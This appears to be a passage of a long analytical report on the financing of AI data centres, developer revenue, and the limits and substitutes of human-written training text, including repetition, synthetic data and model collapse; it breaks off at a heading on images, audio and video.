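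The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, spent $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Its 2026 figure of $777 billion is higher than Fitzgerald's, probably because it counts more companies. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total that year, and the analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's chart add up to about $1.1 trillion. The analysts expect almost no growth after that, with spending of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

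Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity differ partly because people measure the gigawatt differently. Besides the $38 billion used earlier for training costs, Epoch AI has published an estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the gigawatt also covers cooling and other overheads, the cost is nearer $30 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At $30 billion, spending of $1.1 trillion would pay for 37 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025.

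Long-range totals vary even more. Arshad reports that Citigroup expects large technology companies to spend over $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, while a Brookings study puts American investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion. A sponsored article in The Information gives a total of nearly $7 trillion by 2030, based on McKinsey's forecast that data centres will need 156 gigawatts. Citigroup's total looks low, since Vanguard's figures add up to $4.2 trillion for 2026 to 2029, although not all of that is for AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates of over $5 trillion in five years, with about half coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

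### Profits, shares, bonds and private loans

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for nearly everything out of the cash they generated. They are still very profitable, but a company's profits can rise while its cash falls. A company that buys $60 billion of servers with a useful life of six years pays $60 billion at once but deducts only $10 billion a year from its profits.

Epoch AI compared the cash generated by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, with their capital spending. From 2023 to early 2026, the cash they generated grew by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%. If those trends continued, the companies' total spending would overtake their total cash generation around the third quarter of 2026, with Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta in autumn 2027. Alphabet and Meta reached it sooner, as Fitzgerald finds that Amazon,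 Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. One quarter may be unrepresentative, and Google's $9.1 billion shortfall included a European fine and a stock of chips for resale. But over the past twelve months, the four largest companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Capital spending will probably keep growing faster than operating cash. According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' annual capital spending would rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash by about $340 billion. The $194 billion difference would use up almost all the cash the four largest had left over in the year to September 2025.

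A company can fill such a gap by selling new shares. It never has to repay the money, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder. Companies can also issue bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. The hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That equals about 40% of their capital spending. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the industry, including chip makers and data centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

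Private credit funds lend directly to companies, often with money from insurers and pension funds. They and other investors can also lend to a company that owns a single data centre, with the future rent as security. Meta has a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion, outside investors will provide the other $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Most of the cost will therefore probably never appear in Meta's capital spending, even though Meta's rent pays for it. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, which together are more than five times what it plans to invest in 2026.

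AI developers and smaller cloud companies have shorter track records and less cash, so lenders often want a promise from a richer company. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, could borrow because Meta agreed to buy any computing power Nebius failed to sell. In other deals, the promise comes from a supplier.

### How Anthropic got $34.5 billion of chips without buying them

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, though its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where nearly all the money came from.

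To finance the chips, Apollo's funds, Blackstone and several banks agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. AI XPV buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the TPU systems. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in line with the hardware that secures it.

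Broadcom, which earns money on every TPU, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. It would then pay whatever the guaranteed lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Place in line | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
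| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

Lenders in the B group get 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2, which on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic less than that, because the A2 lenders also get their money back first, which would be worth something even without the guarantee.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before it had repaid any of the debt, and the racks sold for $32 billion. The senior lenders would get back their full $30 billion, and the junior lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom would pay nothing, because its guarantee matters only if the racks sell for less than the senior debt. If they sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $10 billion. Part of the 2.75 points therefore pays for being repaid first, so the guarantee could be worth at most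 $660 million on the A2 debt.

The buildings have similar financing. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in return for its support.

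Lenders still charged 7.75% on Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt, perhaps because Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Fluidstack pays no rent on an unfinished building, so if the whole site were delayed by a year, about $250 million of interest would come due with no rent to cover it.

### What lenders' willingness proves

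Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. By May, its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. If lenders would finance Anthropic when it was smaller, they should be willing to lend it much more now. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a programme for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

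This argument is weakened by the fact that most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google at least as much as on Anthropic. Only the $4.5 billion of junior chip debt, 13% of the total for the chips, had no guarantor. The arrangement is also hard to repeat on the planned scale. Twenty gigawatts at the price of the first deal would need up to $690 billion, and guarantees in the same proportion would total about $580 billion, almost nine years of Broadcom's AI chip revenue at its latest quarterly rate. The guarantees would not all be outstanding at once, because Broadcom's exposure falls as Anthropic and other developers pay. Even so, lenders in later deals would have to rely more on the AI developers themselves, or other large companies would have to share the risk.

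The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Broadcom's guarantee is circular because Broadcom is using its own credit to help Anthropic, a customer, buy its products. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a big customer and have to pay out on the guarantee at the same time.

The opacity comes from obligations that do not appear on company balance sheets as debt. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and commitments exceed $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as ordinary debt. The total somewhat overstates the danger, because a company that honours a purchase commitment gets chips or electricity in return. But it can't easily cancel the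 order if its customers disappear.

Epoch AI and the Bank do not really contradict each other. The guarantees make it easier to raise money while revenue is growing, but they also pass one company's losses on to others when growth stops.

### How a fall in revenue or chip prices would spread

A developer's lease payments stay the same even if its revenue is lower than expected. Anthropic's compute commitments total $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million within one quarter, so it has little profit to fall back on if growth stops.

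After a default, lenders' losses would depend heavily on what the used chips were worth. If Anthropic repaid its chip debt in equal amounts over five years, it would still owe 60% after two years. If the racks lost 28% of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, they would then be worth 52% of their original price, slightly less than the debt. If they lost 45% a year, they would be worth 30%, enough to cover only half of the remaining debt. Prices would probably fall fastest when lenders needed to sell, because a slump in demand for AI would put many similar racks on the market at once.

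Whether a data centre pays for itself also depends on how long its chips last. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year over its lifetime, including construction, electricity and a return for investors. The annual cost would be $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave says older Nvidia chips still earn good returns long past their expected lifespan. He has an interest in saying so, but the rise in chip rents during 2026 supports his claim. It is still unclear what old chips will earn once new ones are plentiful.

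Data centre owners currently have a wide margin. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes in nearly $200 million a month when it opens. For a gigawatt, that would be about $24 billion a year, so rents could fall by almost two thirds and still cover the $8.5 billion annual cost. If the chips lasted three years, rents could fall by a little under half.

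Losses beyond that point would reach lenders and guarantors. Investors who had lost money on AI shares might then sell other assets, including government bonds, to reduce their own borrowing. That would make borrowing more expensive for governments and eventually for households. The Bank thinks AI's demand for capital may already be pushing up interest rates around the world. New data centres would also be harder to finance, and orders for chips would drop. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 30% of capital spending by the S&P 500, the largest American listed companies, in 2025. Analysts' forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026) put their share at 52% by 2028. If the five halved their spending that year, the total for all 500 would fall by about a quarter.

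Shortly before the Bank's report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. But no large AI borrower had stopped paying, so the episode gives little information about the loans and guarantees.

### Whether revenue can keep up

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Since 2024, revenue has therefore grown at least as fast as the two companies' computing bills, which triple each year at OpenAI and quadruple at Anthropic. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts everything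 customers pay for its models on other companies' cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

Growth shows signs of slowing. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which suggests little growth in August and September, though the two measures aren't exactly comparable.

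The table gives a rough projection of what it would take for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute bill to keep tripling each year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic will spend about $30 billion if its fourth quarter resembles its third. The projection assumes that they can afford to spend 60% of revenue on compute, roughly Anthropic's share in the third quarter, when it almost broke even. It also uses Epoch AI's estimate that a data centre costing $38 billion up front costs $8.5 billion a year over its life. The table's last column adds up the hyperscalers' capital spending in Vanguard's chart.

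| Year | Compute bill of the two developers | Revenue they need | Value of the data centres they need | Hyperscalers' spending since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $80 billion | $130 billion | $0.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2027 | $240 billion | $400 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $720 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $4.6 trillion |

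Revenue is already below the level required in the table. OpenAI's planned computing bill for 2026 is larger than its annual revenue, which had only just passed $40 billion in August, so investors are paying the difference. They may keep paying it for a while, but they would have to believe that revenue will reach $1.2 trillion by 2028. If revenue kept tripling, You and Bye point out, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast.

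Total investment would become a problem soon afterwards. By 2028 the two developers would need data centres worth nearly as much as the hyperscalers had spent in four years, and by 2029 twice as much as the hyperscalers had spent in five. Other companies also build data centres, but the hyperscalers need theirs for other customers as well. If owners charged twice their costs, each dollar of rent would pay for half as much equipment, which would postpone the problem by less than eight months.

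Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the industry's chips, they can keep growing at the same pace only if total investment grows faster. That total is already near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks faster growth would require "dramatic economic changes". Larger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI has estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead times, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

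Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Analysts expect spending to be flat from 2027. If chip performance per dollar kept growing 1.5 times a year, the amount of computing power added each year would then also grow 1.5 times a year, down from 2.5 times recently.

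## How much human-written text there is to train on

The supply of human-written text grows slowly, and paying people to write more would be expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This calculation comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of the supply of training text. The team, mostly from Epoch AI, revised the study thoroughly in 2024.

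### From web pages to usable tokens

The revised estimate starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. The team put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published estimate of 510 trillion tokens comes from combining a range of values for each input. The true number could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the size of Google's index is uncertain. Epoch AI rounded the estimate to 500 trillion in its 2024 study of scaling. The study's introduction mislabels the tokens as words, but 500 trillion tokens is about 400 trillion English words.

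Much of this text is useless for training. In one experiment cited by Villalobos and colleagues, researchers filtered Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size and then discarded half of what was left. The model trained on the remaining tenth did best. From this and similar results, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model noticeably worse. That leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

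The last adjustment is for repetition, since a model can learn from the same text more than once. The team assumed that repetition multiplies the effective amount of data by three to five. For example, keeping a fifth of the indexed web gives about 100 trillion tokens, and training on them repeatedly is equivalent to having about 300 trillion. The 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues also gives 300 trillion as its central estimate of the effective stock, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

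The 2022 version had expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because it assumed that roughly half of such text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. These changes made the forecast date four years later, although the web itself had hardly grown.

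The team expects the indexed web to grow by 0 to 10% a year, since old pages disappear as new ones appear. AI writes some of the new text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated pages from its web data because training on such text can make a model worse.

### Why the need for text grows more slowly than compute

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter from the formula for the loss, which is roughly:

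loss = floor + A ÷ parameters^0.35 + B ÷ tokens^0.35

With a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Because the two exponents are about equal, the loss is lowest when the two fractions are equal. A ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A:

tokens ÷ parameters = 2.85^(1 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 20

The budget doesn't appear in this result, so the best ratio is the same for small and large runs. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, and the number of parameters is a twentieth of the number of tokens, so:

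compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ 20

tokens = √(compute × 20 ÷ 6)

A hundred times the compute therefore needs only ten times the text. If compute grows four times a year, the need for text doubles each year. For the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projected for 2030:

√(2 × 10²⁹ × 20 ÷ 6) ≈ 820 trillion tokens

820 trillion ÷ 20 ≈ 41 trillion parameters

That is almost three times the effective stock of human text, even counting repetition. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need only 56 trillion tokens under the same rule.

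### Why developers use more text than the rule requires

Developers often train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter to make a model cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, training at five times the recommended ratio takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

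Sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, further increase the need for training text. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models with different shares of inactive parameters. With compute held constant, the best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token then took less arithmetic, so the same compute covered more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms the shift towards fewer active parameters in newer training runs.

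*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, uses results from Abnar and colleagues to estimate how much extra text this takes. A model that uses one in eight of its parameters needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for Llama 3.1 405B, and the essay multiplies this by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter. The table applies the different ratios to two sizes of training run.

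| Basis for the ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Text for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | Text for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 56 trillion | 820 trillion |
| Meta's experiments | 40 | 79 trillion | 1,150 trillion |
| Five times the Chinchilla rule | 100 | 125 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| Very sparse model | 240 | 190 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

The last row is the least certain. Abnar and colleagues used compute budgets of around 10²⁰ FLOP, millions of times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, and the best ratio may be different at Astra's scale. But sparse models are now common, and their developers train them on a lot of text. The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about one in 33.

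| Model | Year | Training text | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.4 trillion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |

The figure for Z.ai's GLM-5 comes from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, and the figures for GPT-3 and Qwen3 come from Epoch AI's list of training sets. That list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times as many as for any other language model. This figure is doubtful, because the list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model that OpenAI released on the same day.

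### How the forecast stands at the end of 2026

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to forecast when developers would use up the stock. One continued the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4 times a year. The other calculated the text needed from expected compute and the Chinchilla rule. Together they gave an 80% chance that a training run would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. By 2028 the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, they would use the full stock by 2027. At a hundred times, they would use it by 2025.

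The first year of the forecast range is almost over, and no reliable published figure for the size of a training set comes close to the full stock of text. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the indexed web. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is a fourteenth of the indexed web but more than a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text in the example above.

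Published training sets have also stopped growing. Villalobos and colleagues started from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that to roughly 90 trillion by now. The largest sets published in 2026 are smaller than Qwen3's. This could mean that good text is getting harder to find, but the developers who publish these figures have much less compute than the leading developers. By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, around 1% of GPT-6 Astra's.

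OpenAI doesn't disclose how much text it used to train GPT-6 Astra. If all the compute had gone to training on text at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, the model would have needed about 325 trillion tokens, slightly more than the central estimate of today's effective stock of human-written text. OpenAI probably used a lower ratio, and some of the compute may have gone to reinforcement learning, which doesn't need new human text.

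When the text will run out now depends mostly on how many tokens per parameter the leading developers use. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run needs 400 trillion tokens when it reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 53 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The largest runs will reach that level in early 2029 if they grow five times a year from September 2026, or in about 2034 if they grow only as fast as the record has grown since Grok 4. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a run needs the same amount of text at only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest runs would reach between summer 2027 and mid-2029. The original estimate of 2028 is therefore still reasonable for sparse models but looks early for dense ones.

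Progress would continue after that date, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundred times more compute before levelling off. However, these models would cost more to run and perform somewhat worse than models trained with the same compute and enough text.

### Text that exists but may not be used

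Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms together hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of text and that messaging apps hold about the same amount, most of which search engines can't reach. Adding the upper estimate for the indexed web brings the total to about 3,000 trillion. Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human training data is therefore wrong if it refers to all the text in existence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this.

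Developers can't easily add this text to their training sets. Many of the messages are private, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Competing companies each hold part of the text, so no developer could get all of it, and much of it is of poor quality. Even with full access, developers would run out of text only about 19 months later. Three times as much text allows nine times as much training compute, and compute that grows fourfold each year takes about that long to grow ninefold.

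Access to public websites is getting harder too. Most sites have a robots.txt file that lists which crawlers (automated programs) may copy their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training sets, using archived copies of their robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. The share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest and most important sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year.

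The share of text behind such a ban rose most on news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. Sites also treat companies differently. In one of the three sets, the most important sites barred OpenAI's crawler from 26% of their text, Anthropic's from 13% and Meta's from 4%. They barred Google's search crawler from only 1%, probably because they want to appear in search results.

Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt. In the three sets, 45 to 55% of the text came from sites whose terms restricted its use. If every developer obeyed those terms and lost half the text, the largest training run the remaining text could support would be a quarter of the size, and developers would run out of text about a year sooner. Losing the 7% behind robots.txt bans would mean running out only about five weeks sooner. The loss of quality could matter more, because news and forums contain recent events and discussions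 that are hard to find elsewhere.

These restrictions are weaker than they look. A robots.txt file isn't legally binding in itself, and Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore terms of service. A site that bars crawlers today also can't remove the copies developers already have. But blocking has become easier since the audit. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

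Some publishers sell access instead. By 2024 OpenAI had agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, among others. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, because most individual writers couldn't prove that a developer had used their work or afford to sue. But it thought copyright could make books and good journalism harder to get, since publishers can afford lawyers.

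American court decisions in 2025 fit that expectation. In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could legally train models on books it had bought and scanned, but not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the writers hadn't shown that Meta's models harmed sales of their books. But he warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal. In Germany, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

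The cost of books depends heavily on how a developer gets them. A typical book has about 100,000 tokens, so Anthropic's settlement works out at 3 cents per token. At that price, a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would cost about $1 trillion. If a developer could buy books for $10 each and scan them, as Alsup's ruling allows, a trillion tokens would cost $100 million plus the cost of scanning. A leading developer could afford that, but it would need ten million different books.

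## Training beyond the supply of human text

A developer that runs short of new text can train on the old text again, have a model rewrite it, or use pictures and sound. It can also set the model tasks and let it learn from its successes. Most experiments measuring how much these methods help used models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Training on the same text again

A model doesn't learn everything it could from a text in one pass, so a second pass usually helps. After many passes it begins to overfit, memorising particular documents without improving its predictions for new text.

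Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. From all the runs they fitted a formula, in which r is the number of passes after the first:

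effective text = unique text × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r ÷ 15)))

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times the unique text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| no limit | 16 times |

Villalobos and colleagues based their allowance for repetition on this result, but capped it at five times the unique text because developers rarely make enough passes over the text to gain more.

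Newer experiments support their caution. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after about five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. At those points, five passes are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the unique text, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times. Too much repetition can also do harm, which the 2023 formula can't represent. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text.

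It is unclear whether the largest models benefit as much from repeated text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million parameters and found that repetition helps less as models grow. According to their fitted formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can give a model with 3 billion parameters the equivalent of three times its unique text, but a model with a trillion parameters only 1.2 times. Chai and Xiong found that model size hardly mattered if the unique text grew with the model. Chai and Xiong took the value of repeated text directly from measured runs, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted curve, which magnifies small errors. But a model with a trillion parameters is hundreds of times larger than any that either group trained, so a threefold gain for the largest models is plausible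 but unproven.

Better training methods can get more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) examined how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. Under the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. The researchers used up to 30 times the normal weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes together.

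Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but the team trained one small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit. On mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion. However, the 5.17 figure is a theoretical limit that assumes ever more and ever larger models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set is 165,000 times the size of the team's.

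Such gains also depend on the baseline. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, had seemed to learn much more from repeated text than ordinary models did. Xu, Wu and colleagues found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that this advantage largely disappeared once the ordinary models had strong weight decay too. Hiding random words from an ordinary model still helped, but only as much as adding 30% more unique text would.

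### Rewriting text and learning from stronger models

The most common way to make synthetic text is to ask a model to rewrite a web page, for example as an encyclopaedia article or a set of questions and answers. Rewriting removes clutter and presents the same facts in new words.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbooks generated from scratch did clearly worse. Format also matters. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining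 Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens and got the best results from tables, maths problems, FAQs and tutorials.

Rewriting documents speeds up training by more than it extends a fixed supply of text, but the second gain matters more to a developer short of text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), 32 rewritten versions of every document made the original text go only 1.48 times as far. Combining the versions into one long document raised this to 1.80. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, although they used a very small model to write the paraphrases.

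A stronger model can also add its own knowledge and reasoning to training text. The company Pleias and its academic partners turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning, using examples from a frontier model. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a model with about 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 11 to 17 points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. The model still did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, because the articles covered too little.

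Training on a stronger model's output helps a follower catch up, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. It can instead run its own model longer on each answer, generate several candidates and train on the best. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that producing a training set this way might take about as much compute as the training itself.

### Model collapse

Errors could build up if models learn from other models' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this by training a series of models, each on the previous one's output. The later models got worse, an effect now called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

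When models train on text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from a thousand documents written by its predecessor. Even if every model reproduces that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the next thousand documents mentions the disease. Once that happens, no later model can learn about it.

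*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) changed one condition of the experiment by training each new model on the original human data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. The original documents stayed in the training set however many generations followed, and the collapse no longer occurred. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulating synthetic data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

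Developers' practice is much closer to the second experiment. They keep their archives of human text, add synthetic text and remove defective output. The main difference is that new web pages may contain unlabelled model-written text, which makes older archives more valuable.

Recent training sets contain a lot of synthetic text. The training-data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The K2 team at a university in Abu Dhabi used a training set of 22 trillion tokens for its K2-Horizon models. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, including solutions to 250 million maths problems.

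The team didn't check most of those solutions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid reasoning, which strict checking would discard. Variety was harder to achieve than correctness, since a model asked for millions of similar texts soon repeats itself. The team therefore combined many randomly chosen features in each request and tested the output for repetition by compressing it, because repetitive text compresses better.

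These models perform well, so large amounts of synthetic text evidently don't cause collapse in one round of training. But synthetic text has only supplemented human text, which seems to matter more as models grow. The mixture that worked best for K2 models with 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion, where ordinary web text was more useful. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

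### Images, audio and video

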